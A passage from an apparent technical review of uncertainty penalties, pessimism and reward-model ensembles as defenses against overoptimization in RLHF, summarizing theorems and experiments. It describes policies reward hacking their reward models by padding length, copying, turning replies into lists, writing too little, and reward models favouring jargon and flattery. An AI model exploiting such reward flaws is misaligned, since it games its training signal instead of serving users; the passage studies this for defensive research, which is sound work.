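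The bound holds for any comparison policy, not only the best one, so the pessimistic policy does nearly as well as every policy that the data cover well. Zhu and colleagues also construct a problem with four possible responses in which maximizing the best-fitting reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however large the number of comparisons n. The pessimistic policy's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

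The reference vector does the same work as the reference responses in AdvPO: it cancels the features that all the responses share.

The bound is numerically weak. Its main term is divided by γ = 1/(2 + e^(−R) + e^R), where R limits the size of the rewards. This multiplies the term by about 5 when R = 1 and by about 150 when R = 5, because the size of a large reward gap is hard to estimate from nearly unanimous choices.

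### When the true reward lies outside the region

These guarantees depend above all on the region containing the true reward. Biased labels or missing features can break this premise, and more data can then make matters worse. Take the earlier example in which hurried labellers choose a worthless feature 62% of the time, so that its learned weight is about 0.5 and its true weight is 0. A cautious developer subtracts three standard deviations:

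- With 100 comparisons, the standard deviation is 0.20 and the cautious weight is −0.1, so the policy has no reason to add the feature.
- With 10,000 comparisons, the standard deviation is 0.02 and the cautious weight is 0.44, so the policy adds it.

The extra labels shrink the region around the wrong value until it no longer contains the true value. Pessimism then offers almost no protection, even though the formula gives a tighter guarantee.

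The regions used in practice also do not meet the theorems' definition of a confidence region. Five reward models trained from the same pretrained network do not bound the error on every response, and Zhang and colleagues tuned b because they could not determine the right value in advance. They note that a small region may miss the true reward, while a large one makes training too cautious. Brown and colleagues' Atari results show how a plausible posterior can fail, since in Seaquest even its 5th percentile ranked doing nothing above playing well.

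Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, avoid assuming that the model class contains the truth. They assume only that the reward model's average squared error on the starting policy's responses is at most ε². Biased labels count towards this error. The price is a limit on what any method can achieve. Let the coverage number be the average, over the comparison policy's responses, of

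(comparison policy's probability) / (starting policy's probability)

Every method has cases where it loses at least ¼√(coverage × ε²). If the comparison policy always gives a response that the starting policy writes 1% of the time, coverage is 100. With ε = 0.1, the loss in those cases is at least 0.25, on a scale where rewards run from 0 to 1 or more.

Best-of-n does not generally reach this limit, and its worst-case loss grows with n. Huang and colleagues match the limit, up to a constant, by replacing the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence, which charges more for making rare responses common. The resulting policy gives each response the probability

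π₀(y|x) · max(0, (r̂(x, y) − c)/β)

where c makes the probabilities sum to 1. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and β = 0.1, no response becomes more than 11 times as likely as before. Under a KL penalty of the same strength, a response scored 1 gains a factor of about 22,000 relative to one scored 0. In a test on school mathematics problems, best-of-n accuracy rose and then fell as n grew, while the chi-squared method did not decline.

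This method needs no ensemble or posterior, but it does not detect where human data stop constraining the reward. It uses rarity under the starting policy as a substitute for uncertainty, and a developer still has to choose β without knowing the reward error or the coverage.

Other recent guarantees depend on stronger simplifications. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves that a penalty based on novelty can improve on best-of-n, but only for linear models and small two-layer networks with idealized training. The paper calls this setting a "simplified abstraction" and does not present it as a realistic model of language or rewards.

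### Pessimism can favour what nobody judged

Some methods drop the reward and train a policy to win comparisons against an opponent policy. Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025) show in *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* that pessimism in these methods can push a policy into the region that the human data doesn't constrain.

Suppose labellers always prefer response 1 to response 2, and have never compared response 3 with anything. The opponent may choose any response, and the adversary may choose any preferences that fit the data. If the policy always gives response 1, the opponent gives response 3, and the adversary decides that response 3 always wins. The policy's only defence is to give response 3 as well, since a response ties with itself. Let q be the probability that it does so, and let it give response 1 otherwise:

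- Against response 3, the policy's worst-case chance of winning is q/2.
- Against response 1, it is (1 − q)/2.

The best choice is q = ½, so the cautious policy spends half of its responses on the one that nobody judged. Pessimism about rewards avoids this because it gives the unjudged response a low score.

Gupta and colleagues fix the problem by restricting the opponent to responses the data cover. They prove their policy then beats any covered policy with probability at least ½ − 2√(Kε), where K measures how far the opponent may stray from the data and ε measures how much the plausible preferences disagree on the data. With K = 1 and ε = 0.01, the bound guarantees only a 30% chance of winning. The proof again assumes that the true preferences are among the plausible ones.

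Their experiments used a 770-million-parameter policy for summaries and an eight-billion-parameter one for dialogue. With Gemini 1.5 Flash as the judge, the pessimistic policy's summaries won 63% of comparisons with those from ordinary reinforcement learning. They also stayed about as long as the summaries labellers had preferred. These runs did not explicitly pull the opponent towards the data, because the starting policy already resembled the source of the data. They therefore do not test the restriction separately.

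### The cost of caution

*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) describes a trade-off in which pessimism reduces overestimation but adds underestimation. Suppose two summaries in an unfamiliar style each have a mean score of 3 and a variance of 4, but the first has a true reward of 5 and the second has a true reward of 1. Subtracting half the variance lowers both scores to 1, below the 1.5 that a conventional summary reliably earns. The penalty therefore forgoes a gain of 3.5 on the first summary and prevents a loss of 0.5 on the second.

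Ramachandran and Amir proved that maximizing the posterior mean reward gives the highest expected reward if the posterior is exactly right. Penalizing uncertainty is therefore worthwhile mainly when the estimated mean is untrustworthy, or when the harm from a bad response is much greater than the benefit from a good one. In Breakout, a cautious rule would have rejected the best policy that Brown and colleagues tested.

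A KL penalty has a similar drawback. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trained policies on a pessimistic reward without a KL penalty, and found a high-quality policy that the penalty would have excluded for being too far from the starting policy. Similarly, in Gupta and colleagues' summarization experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning padded its summaries and their method did not, even though ordinary reinforcement learning stayed closer to the starting policy.

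## Does penalizing uncertainty prevent overoptimization in experiments?

In small experiments with a gold reward model, subtracting an ensemble's disagreement from the reward has usually delayed overoptimization and sometimes prevented it. Much of the benefit comes from averaging several reward models, which needs no uncertainty estimate. The evidence that the penalty itself helps is weaker, and most of it comes from tests whose labels contain no systematic human error.

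### The strongest positive result

Coste and colleagues ran the fullest test in 2023. A 1.4-billion-parameter policy wrote two responses to each of 46,000 instructions, and a seven-billion-parameter gold model labelled the better one. In a second version of the dataset, they flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate the rate at which human labellers disagree. For each of three proxy sizes (7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters), they trained five reward models on identical data with different random seeds.

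For best-of-n, they drew up to 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. They compared single proxies with three ensemble rules: the average score, the minimum score, and the average minus half the variance. With the 44-million-parameter proxies, they found:

- **No label noise:** all three rules ended up to about 30% above the single proxies in gold score, and none overoptimized.
- **25% label noise:** all three rules ended up to about 75% above the single proxies. The minimum and the variance rule did not overoptimize, but the average did.

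Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance rule reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01) prevented it without noticeably reducing performance. A single proxy needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the final gold score considerably. When the researchers extended the noisy runs from 3,000 to 10,000 steps with the small penalty, the ensembles' gold scores stayed stable.

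When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, a policy trained on a single proxy named the right one and then repeated several times that it was a major hub. The policies trained on ensembles gave shorter answers, though these also contained invented details.

With noisy labels, the variance among the five proxies grew about 2.5-fold when a policy was trained on their average score, as a useful warning should. It grew only about 20% when the reward included a variance penalty, so the penalty kept the policy to responses the proxies agreed on.

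Four proxies worked about as well as five, and a wide range of penalty strengths gave similar gold scores, so the result did not depend on delicate tuning. Penalizing uncertainty also added to the gains from larger proxies and more data. However, the researchers chose each method's KL coefficient using final gold scores, which a developer with only human labels would not have.

### How much of the gain comes from averaging?

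An ensemble can help in two ways, and a simple model separates them. Suppose the score from member k is

r_k = true reward + shared error + own error of member k

Averaging K reward models doesn't reduce the error they share, but if their individual errors are independent, it shrinks the typical size of those errors by a factor of √K, to 45% with five models. Disagreement between the models measures only the individual errors. If these are equally large for every response, a variance penalty lowers every score by about the same amount and doesn't change which response wins, so all of the benefit comes from averaging. The penalty adds something only if the individual errors are larger for some responses than for others, as they should be where the data don't constrain the reward.

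We can compare the two effects using Coste and colleagues' win rates. The table gives, for 25% label noise, the share of prompts on which each rule's final response had a higher gold score than a single proxy's. A rule that added nothing would win on 50% of prompts.

| Optimizer and proxy size | Average | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Best-of-n, 44 million | 57.8% | 58.2% |
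| Best-of-n, 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, 7 million | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, 1.3 billion | 56.2% | 63.1% |

Under best-of-n, averaging alone accounts for between two thirds and 95% of the gain over 50%. Under reinforcement learning, it accounts for less than half of the gain, and almost none with the smallest proxies. This makes sense if the penalty matters mainly when a policy can move far from the training data, since best-of-n can only choose among responses that the starting policy already generates.

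A later test with larger models found less benefit from the penalty. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, trained reward models from an eight-billion-parameter language model on four public preference datasets, then used reinforcement learning to train a three-billion-parameter policy against each reward model. GPT-4o-mini compared the policy's responses with GPT-4o's throughout training. Before reinforcement learning, the policy won 14.6% of these comparisons.

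| Reward used in training | Steps until the win rate peaked | Peak win rate |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 640 | 49.1% |
| Average of five | 896 | 47.0% |
| Minimum of five | 896 | 50.3% |
| Average of five minus half the variance | 896 | 47.8% |
| Sun and colleagues' own method | 960 | 54.7% |

All three ensemble rules postponed the decline by the same number of steps, so averaging alone could explain the delay. The variance penalty's peak was less than a point higher than the average's, and both were slightly below the single model's. On the RewardBench benchmark, the average was the most accurate of the three rules at 84.8%, compared with 84.0% for the variance penalty and 82.4% for the minimum.

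In October 2026, Fu and Xue published a comparison that favours the plain average more clearly. They trained four 1.1-billion-parameter reward models on fewer than 10,000 human comparisons, then trained policies on the average, the minimum and the variance rule. They compared each of these policies with policies trained on their own merged reward model, but didn't compare them with one another. GPT-4.1 nano judged the responses. The table shows how often the merged-model policy won and lost, for two versions that differ in how many copies of a layer were active in training. The remaining judgments were ties.

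| Opponent's reward | Four copies active: wins / losses | Six copies active: wins / losses |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 11.8% / 17.1% | 22.0% / 17.6% |
| Average minus variance penalty | 16.5% / 9.6% | 23.9% / 13.7% |
| Minimum | 27.0% / 9.6% | 28.3% / 11.5% |

The policy trained on the average was the hardest to beat in both columns, and the one trained on the minimum was the easiest. This evidence is indirect, because beating a common opponent does not guarantee winning a direct comparison. Still, neither cautious rule showed any advantage over averaging, even though the experiment used reinforcement learning with the KL coefficient of 0.01 that Coste and colleagues recommended.

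### Evidence that the penalty itself helps

To isolate the penalty's effect, an experiment should keep the reward estimate fixed and change only whether uncertainty is subtracted from it. Zhai and colleagues did this with their five-member ensemble of diverse low-rank adapters. A gold model with six billion parameters labelled pairs of Reddit summaries. The reward model had 350 million parameters and the policy had 1.3 billion. Across four seeds, policies trained on the ensemble's average reward overoptimized significantly, but adding the penalty eliminated the overoptimization. The policy's proxy score fell while its gold score rose, which is consistent with the penalty keeping the policy away from overrated responses.

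Their penalty lowers a response's reward by its standard deviation minus the average standard deviation of earlier responses, so a response that is less uncertain than usual earns a small bonus. They combine it with a KL penalty because they think the KL penalty alone fails to protect against some overrated responses. For a single response, the KL term is β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)], which is negative if training has made the response rarer. Suppose the starting policy writes a bad response 0.1% of the time and the current policy writes it 0.05% of the time. The term is then −0.69β, and subtracting it raises the response's reward. If the policy happens to sample this response and the reward model overrates it, the KL penalty gives no protection, but an uncertainty penalty might.

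Zhai and colleagues also trained seven-billion-parameter policies and reward models on human comparisons of assistant responses. Their method reached a clearly higher gold score than ordinary reinforcement learning. But the latter used a single, fully fine-tuned reward model, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of averaging, adapters and the penalty. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may be too large for good responses that differ only slightly from the training data.

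A Bayesian uncertainty estimate needs only one trained model, so it offers another way to test the penalty without averaging. Yang and colleagues estimated a 70-million-parameter proxy's uncertainty with a Laplace approximation and subtracted it from the proxy's score. They used best-of-n with up to 12,500 responses from a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, and the same seven-billion-parameter gold model as Coste and colleagues. Without the penalty, the gold score of the selected responses began to fall at large n. Subtracting the uncertainty largely prevented this. Penalties based on variance and standard deviation performed about equally well. Averaging several proxies also helped a great deal, and adding the Laplace penalty to the average helped further.

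This supports the penalty itself, since the proxy's score was the same with and without it. The paper's conclusion also says the method achieved the highest gold reward in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, but the results section reports only best-of-n. It is therefore still unclear how well this estimator works in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, which is the harder test.

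A penalty can also make training more reliable without improving the average result. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* multiplies each response's KL term by the variance of its reward, so that the policy maximizes

r̂(x, y) − σ²(x, y) · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

The best policy under a constraint of this form gives each response a probability proportional to π₀ · exp(r̂ / (βσ²)), where β sets the strength of the constraint. The ratio of reward to variance therefore determines how far a response's probability can rise. In the main test, r̂ and σ² came from ten 2-billion-parameter reward models. The researchers trained 80 small GPT-2 policies with this objective and 80 with an ordinary KL penalty, then scored them all with an 8-billion-parameter reward model.

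| | Ordinary KL penalty | KL penalty weighted by variance |
|---|---|---|
| Average true reward | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Variance of true reward across policies | 0.076 | 0.012 |
| Policies worse than the starting policy | 29% | 5% |

Risk fell by a statistically significant amount, but the difference in average reward was not significant. Both groups trained on the ensemble's average score, so averaging cannot explain the fall in risk. A change in the overall strength of the KL penalty might explain it, because the new objective weights the penalty by the variance instead of by 1, and a policy held closer to its starting point will vary less between runs.

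One weakness of the method is that if all ten reward models give a response the same wrong score, σ² is zero and the KL penalty on that response vanishes. The accompanying theory rules this out by assuming that reward errors have a mean of zero and are independent across responses. In further tests with policies of up to seven billion parameters, the researchers built the zero-mean assumption into the data. A language model gave each response a range of plausible scores, training used a random score from the range, and the midpoint counted as the true reward. In one of these tests, the share of policies worse than the starting policy fell from 36% to 7%, again with no change in average reward.

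### Reward models that output a distribution

Some newer methods replace the ensemble with one model that outputs both a score and an uncertainty. Sun and colleagues' reward model gives each response a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. To predict a choice, it averages the Bradley-Terry probability over both distributions:

P(A preferred to B) = average of 1/(1 + e^(−z)), with z normally distributed with mean μ_A − μ_B and variance σ_A² + σ_B²

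Increasing σ lowers the probability the model assigns to the label when it ranks a pair correctly and raises it when it ranks the pair wrongly. Training therefore makes the model less certain about the kinds of pairs it gets wrong, including pairs that labellers would disagree on.

The resulting uncertainty responds to both noisy labels and unfamiliar inputs. It rose as the researchers flipped more of the training labels, up to half of them, and then fell as the reversed preference became the consistent one. Aleatoric uncertainty should behave this way, but this result doesn't show whether the estimate can detect where data are missing. The uncertainty was also higher for mathematics, legal questions, Chinese and Japanese than for ordinary English chat. The five-model ensemble was about equally uncertain on all of them, so it failed to detect the unfamiliar inputs.

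Their penalty doesn't use σ directly. They argue that a large spread matters only relative to the distance between scores, and instead measure how much a response's reward distribution overlaps with those of other recent responses:

overlap = √(2σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²)) · exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(σ₁² + σ₂²)))

Training treats the average overlap as the uncertainty and subtracts ten times this amount from the reward. Setting the factor to zero gave about the same results as an ordinary reward model, so the penalty caused the improvement to a 54.7% peak win rate. A factor of 50 prevented stable learning.

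It is less clear that the penalty worked by detecting unreliable scores, because an overrated response with an unusually high score can receive a smaller penalty than an ordinary one. Suppose every recent response has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A new response with the same distribution overlaps completely with them and loses 10 points. A response with a mean of 4 and the same standard deviation has an overlap of only 0.14 and loses 1.4 points, so its lead grows from 4 points to 12.6. Even if its standard deviation were 3, its overlap would be 0.52, and it would still lose less than the typical response. The method may instead work by changing the scale and shape of the reward, and the comparison with ordinary reward models doesn't rule this out.

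Pan and colleagues apply calibrated uncertainty to group-based reinforcement learning, which samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Their method gives less weight to uncertain scores, whereas the standard algorithm treats all scores as equally reliable, and they report less reward hacking on three preference datasets. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* likewise reduces the reward in proportion to uncertainty, combining the model's uncertainty about unfamiliar behaviour with disagreement among annotators. Combining them may suit a cautious policy, but it makes the penalty less specific to responses where human data doesn't constrain the reward. A familiar response that annotators disagree about could lose more reward than an unfamiliar one that no annotator has judged.

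### Control tasks and demonstrations

Simulated control tasks have an advantage over language because the true reward is known exactly, but good performance on them can be misleading. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), Shin, Dragan and Brown learned a distribution over rewards from comparisons of recorded behaviour, then trained policies from the same recordings without further interaction. Before testing this method, they replaced the reward with a trivial one and found that the resulting policy still performed well in many standard benchmarks.

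Algorithms for learning from recordings usually keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour. If that behaviour is good, the reward and its uncertainty hardly affect the policy's score, so a high score on a benchmark with such recordings is no evidence that penalizing uncertainty works. Shin and colleagues therefore selected tasks in which the reward does matter and added new ones.

For demonstrations, the closest counterpart is *CLARE* (Yue and colleagues, 2023), an offline inverse reinforcement learning method that learns from a fixed set of expert recordings together with more varied, lower-quality ones. Its learned reward favours behaviour supported by the recordings over behaviour that appears only in a learned simulation of the environment. In simulated robot locomotion, it outperformed earlier methods, especially when recordings were scarce. But it uses uncertainty about what the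 simulation predicts will happen after an action, not about which of several rewards explains the expert's behaviour. Its results are therefore stronger evidence for caution outside the data than for estimating reward uncertainty.

### What random label noise leaves out

The most favourable language-model results rely on gold labels, sometimes with random flips, which are an unusually harmless kind of error. If a quarter of labels are wrong at random, the better response is still preferred 75% of the time. With enough data, a flexible reward model would learn a gap of log(0.75/0.25) ≈ 1.1 for every pair with a clear winner. It would therefore rank the responses in each such pair correctly, even though the sizes of the gaps would be wrong.

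Systematic errors, such as hurried labellers' preference for longer summaries, would bias every member of an ensemble in the same way. Gold labels contain no such errors, so these tests barely examine case (c), in which the data determine the wrong reward. They do cover case (a), visible disagreement, and some instances of case (b), hidden disagreement.

Random label noise may also exaggerate the value of ensembles. Coste and colleagues found overoptimization under best-of-n difficult to observe without it, so the flipped labels partly created the problem that the cautious rules solved there. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) similarly notes that cautious rules helped particularly under label noise. All five proxies saw the same flipped labels, so averaging could only remove the part of the error that depended on the random seed. That part was evidently large, because the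 proxies' variance was much higher from the start when labels were noisy.

Experiments that use human labels can still miss overoptimization, because the evaluator may share the reward model's mistakes. Fu and Xue's gold model learned from the same human comparisons as their proxies. Zhai and colleagues' evaluator for assistant responses had also trained on the dataset that supplied their comparisons. If the people who labelled these data overvalued confident answers, the proxy and the evaluator could both reward confidence, and the results would show no overoptimization. Eisenstein and colleagues also trained ensembles on human labels and found that the ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it.

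Results from deployed products are also hard to interpret, because several parts of a system can change at once. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), by a ByteDance team, describes an online shopping system whose recommendation policy trains against a frozen ensemble of reward models learned from user behaviour. Sales per user rose by 2.63% compared with the previous system. But the policy, the training method and the handling of business rules also changed, so the gain is only weak evidence about the ensemble's effect.

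### Separating detection from averaging

A more informative experiment would vary averaging and the penalty independently:

| | No penalty | Disagreement penalty |
|---|---|---|
| **One member's score** | Neither | Detection only |
| **Average score** | Averaging only | Both |

Coste and colleagues tested three of these four combinations. They did not test a single member's score minus the ensemble's disagreement, which would show whether disagreement is useful without averaging.

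Even then, a penalty could reduce overoptimization without identifying the right responses to penalize. Suppose uncertainty rises by half a point for every point of reward. Subtracting it halves every difference in reward, which has the same effect on the best policy as doubling the KL coefficient. The policy would overoptimize less, but only because the optimization was weaker. Best-of-n avoids this particular confound because halving every difference leaves the ranking unchanged. This makes Yang and colleagues' result more informative than its small scale suggests.

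Reinforcement learning experiments could include a control in which researchers shuffle the uncertainty estimates among responses to the same prompt, so that the penalties keep their average size but no longer match the responses. If the real penalty produced better responses than the shuffled one at equal KL divergence and response length, the estimates would contain information about where the reward is wrong. To test specifically whether the estimates detect where the data doesn't constrain the reward, researchers could also remove one kind of comparison from the training data, such as those between short and long summaries. Uncertainty should then rise for long summaries and fall again once those comparisons are restored.

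## Why do ensemble members make the same mistakes?

An ensemble can reveal an error only if some members avoid it. Gold-model experiments are a poor guide to how often members avoid errors in human judgments, because gold-model labels contain no systematic human error. In 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels, varied both the pretraining and the fine-tuning of their reward models, and examined what the optimized policies wrote.

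### Equal on held-out data, different after optimization

The five T5 language models that they pretrained at each size (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters) differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of web text each model read. Fine-tuning every model five times per task gave 25 reward models for each task and size. There were three tasks:

- summaries of Reddit posts, with human comparisons
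- replies by a digital assistant, with human comparisons of helpfulness
- summaries of news articles, scored for factual consistency by models that had learned to judge whether one text follows from another

The 3-billion-parameter models averaged 71.4% accuracy on held-out comparisons of Reddit summaries and 69.2% on held-out comparisons of assistant replies. The standard deviation across the 25 models was less than one percentage point, so a developer relying on this usual test would have had no reason to prefer one model over another.

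Reward models differed once one of them was used to select summaries. When a 3-billion-parameter model chose the best of 64 summaries, it scored its choice 2.21 higher on average than a random summary. The gain was 1.96 when scored by models with the same pretraining but a different fine-tuning seed, and 1.68 when scored by models with different pretraining. About a quarter of the apparent gain therefore disappeared under models with different pretraining, even though they fitted the same human judgments equally well. The gap was no smaller for larger models.

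Machine learning researchers call a training procedure underspecified when it reliably produces models that do well on familiar data but whose behaviour elsewhere depends on arbitrary choices such as the random seed. We would expect this if the human judgments leave the learned reward unconstrained on some inputs.

Reinforcement learning widened the differences between reward models. Every 2,000 training steps, the researchers sampled five summaries per prompt from the policy and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The rank correlation fell during training, most of all when the KL penalty was weak. It was substantially lower for pairs with different pretraining. This is case (a), visible disagreement, which an uncertainty penalty relies on.

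### What the ensembles gained

The researchers combined the reward models into ensembles of five. The members of a fine-tuning ensemble shared their pretraining, while those of a pretraining ensemble did not. The researchers judged the results with a larger T5 model fine-tuned on the same human labels. The table shows how often the summary that 3-billion-parameter reward models scored highest out of 64 beat an ordinary output of the starting policy.

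| Reward used to choose | Average score | Average minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | – |
| Fine-tuning ensemble | 87.3% | 87.2% |
| Pretraining ensemble | 90.0% | 89.5% |

Pretraining the members separately helped more than moving from one model to a fine-tuning ensemble. This supports Gleave and Irving's suspicion that their ensemble members were too similar because they shared a pretrained starting point. But the benefit came from averaging the members' rewards. At this reward model size, subtracting the members' disagreement did not improve on the plain average, even when the members were most varied. With the smallest reward models, the subtraction helped slightly, raising the pretraining ensemble's win rate from 72.1% to 73.1%.

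The ensembles made more difference in reinforcement learning. The next table gives the evaluator's average reward for assistant replies when the policy trained against the smallest reward models, averaging the scores within each ensemble.

| KL coefficient | Single model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

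A single model overoptimized at a coefficient of 0.05, where the pretraining ensemble was still improving. At 0.025, the single model and both ensembles had declined, though the pretraining ensemble declined far less. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, neither ensemble's average declined even at 0.01.

These figures may overstate how well every method works, because the evaluator was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models. For the largest reward models, the researchers therefore also used PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not been trained on those comparisons, to judge the outputs. Ensembles again did better than single models, but these judgments also showed more reward hacking, with win rates that fell as policies moved further from their starting point.

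On the factuality task, ensembles helped only a little, and the kind of ensemble hardly mattered. Eisenstein and colleagues conjecture that every reward model for this task led to the same simple strategy of writing very little.

### Five hacks that survived

To see what the policies were exploiting, the researchers trained policies against each member of a pretraining ensemble and against the members' average score, using 770-million-parameter reward models. They found five habits that took the policies far from both the starting policy and the human data:

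- **Lists.** About half of the assistant's replies became lists when the policy trained on the ensemble, and likewise for three of its five members. In the human data, about 8% of preferred replies and about 8% of rejected ones had this form.
- **Length.** Reddit summaries doubled in length. Preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than rejected ones.
- **Copying.** The longest stretch of text that a summary shared with its post also doubled. The data showed a slight preference for copying.
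- **Brevity.** Policies trained for factual consistency quickly began to write much shorter news summaries.
- **Missing numbers.** The same policies also left numbers out.

The researchers conclude that ensembles failed here because all the members agreed that these habits improved the output. The evidence is strong but indirect: policies changed in the same direction whichever reward model they trained against. The researchers did not report how far the members' scores for a list or a long summary differed. Only three of the five members produced the 50% rate for lists, so the members may have valued lists unequally. The ensemble in these runs used the plain average, and a disagreement penalty might have slowed that hack somewhat.

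Which of the three kinds of error were these? The study does not sort them, and the following is an interpretation.

| Hack | Evidence in the training data | Most likely case |
|---|---|---|
| Lists | Equally common in preferred and rejected replies | (b), hidden disagreement |
| Length and copying | Slightly more common in preferred summaries | (b) far from the data, perhaps (c) near it |
| Brevity and missing numbers | Labels concern factual consistency only | (c), the wrong value |

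The classification of lists is less certain than the matching 8% figures suggest. If lists are equally common among winners and losers, then in pairs with exactly one list, the reply with the list won as often as it lost. Such pairs would make up about 15% of the data if lists appeared independently in the two replies. They are evidence against a general bonus for lists, unless the replies with lists tended to be slightly worse in other ways. The data probably constrain the value of ordinary lists fairly well, but less so for kinds of list that labellers rarely saw, such as a list in answer to a question that needs one sentence.

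Errors in how the reward treats length and copying may come from the labels or from extrapolating beyond them. Labellers preferred slightly longer summaries, so a small bonus for length fits the data. If they liked the extra information, the bonus is right at the lengths the data cover, and the error is in extending it to summaries twice as long. If they mistook length for quality, the bonus is wrong even at the lengths the data cover.

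In the factuality task, the reward models may have measured factual consistency correctly, since a summary without numbers cannot get a number wrong. The mistake was to treat factual consistency as all that people want from a summary, and no estimate of uncertainty about factual consistency could reveal that mistake.

### The same labels

The members of an ensemble usually train on the same set of human choices, so they all learn any tendency in those choices. Even a weak tendency can lead them to the same mistake. Suppose labellers choose the response with more technical jargon 54.4% of the time when two responses are otherwise equal. Every well-trained member then learns a jargon bonus of log(0.544/0.456) ≈ 0.18, which predicts exactly how often labellers choose the response with more jargon. But best-of-n always keeps the highest-scoring response, so between two otherwise equal responses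 it picks the one with more jargon every time. The members agree on this pick because they all learned the bonus from the same choices.

The 54.4% comes from real preference data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from Skywork, a dataset behind many open reward models. Annotators chose the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one response used it, and the response with a list-like structure 65.5% of the time when only one had it. Skywork therefore favours lists, unlike the assistant data that Eisenstein and colleagues used. A reward model's bonus for lists can be unsupported by the labels or learned faithfully from them, depending on the dataset.

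The researchers then tested four reward models trained on Skywork, two built on Google's Gemma models and two on Meta's Llama models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They used a language model to rewrite answers so that one feature (length, structure, jargon, flattery of the user or vagueness) became stronger while the rest stayed roughly the same. People then judged a sample of the resulting pairs. On pairs that differed in jargon or vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the majority of human judges more than half the time. On pairs that differed in structure, they disagreed only about 15% of the time, because people liked the structured answers too.

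The fact that four models with different origins share a bias suggests that the labels caused it, but does not prove it. Three commercial language models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) showed similar biases when prompted to judge the pairs. They chose the flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Either the preference data used to train those models have similar flaws, or some of the bias comes from elsewhere.

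### The same pretraining

Human comparisons contain a tiny amount of text compared with a language model's pretraining data. Where the comparisons don't settle a question, the reward model can keep its biases from pretraining. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) showed this by having reward models score every word or word fragment in their vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

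Among ten leading open reward models, those built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The underlying language models showed the same difference before any reward training.

They also trained reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, using the same comparisons and settings. The gap between the two was widest at the start and narrowed during the first third of training, then stopped narrowing and was still there after about 77,000 comparisons. In runs with different amounts of data, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to remove most of the gap. Reward models built on Qwen, a third family, still differed from both of the others after that many.

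This closely fits case (b). The difference shrinks with more comparisons, so it reflects missing data. But an ensemble of five Llama models would probably agree on "freedom" and an ensemble of five Gemma models on "love", so neither would show that the comparisons did not settle the choice. The members of an ensemble that includes both families should disagree.

Eisenstein and colleagues varied much less than this when they pretrained five models with different seeds. The models were trained on different samples of the same web text, with the same architecture and training objective. All five would learn any association common in that text, such as one between lists and helpful advice.

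### The same way of extrapolating

A third cause would apply even if the labels were unbiased and the members shared only their general design. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier findings that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected examples but underestimate it far from the training data. Optimization can move a policy into regions where all the members extrapolate a learned trend in the same direction. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest this is why their ensembles missed the hacks, though they did not test it separately.

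A penalty can fail here. Suppose the summaries in a dataset are 40 to 60 words long, and longer ones in that range really are a little better. Five reward models learn bonuses of 0.040, 0.045, 0.050, 0.055 and 0.060 per extra word. They all extend the trend in a straight line past 60 words, but the true trend ends there.

For a summary with 150 extra words, the average bonus is 7.5 and the standard deviation is about 1.2. The disagreement grows with distance, as it should, but the bonus grows just as fast and is still more than six times as large. Subtracting half the variance lowers the bonus only from 7.5 to 6.8. Variance grows with the square of the extra length, so the penalty eventually grows faster than the bonus, but the penalized reward keeps rising until the summary has 800 extra words.

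The ensemble's spread, like that of a linear Bayesian last layer, reflects uncertainty about the slope but not the possibility that the relationship bends. Members with more varied slopes would still not represent a bend. Eisenstein and colleagues expect similar problems with other estimators that don't account for distance from the training data, including dropout.

### Do different model families make different errors?

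If shared pretraining is part of the problem, one possible remedy is to build an ensemble from unrelated models. There is little direct evidence on reward models, but researchers have compared the errors of language models in general.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. The average was 60% for 71 models on one public leaderboard, where random picks among the three wrong options would match 33% of the time. It was 42% for 349 models on another leaderboard, where random picks would match 13% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture matched more often. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture.

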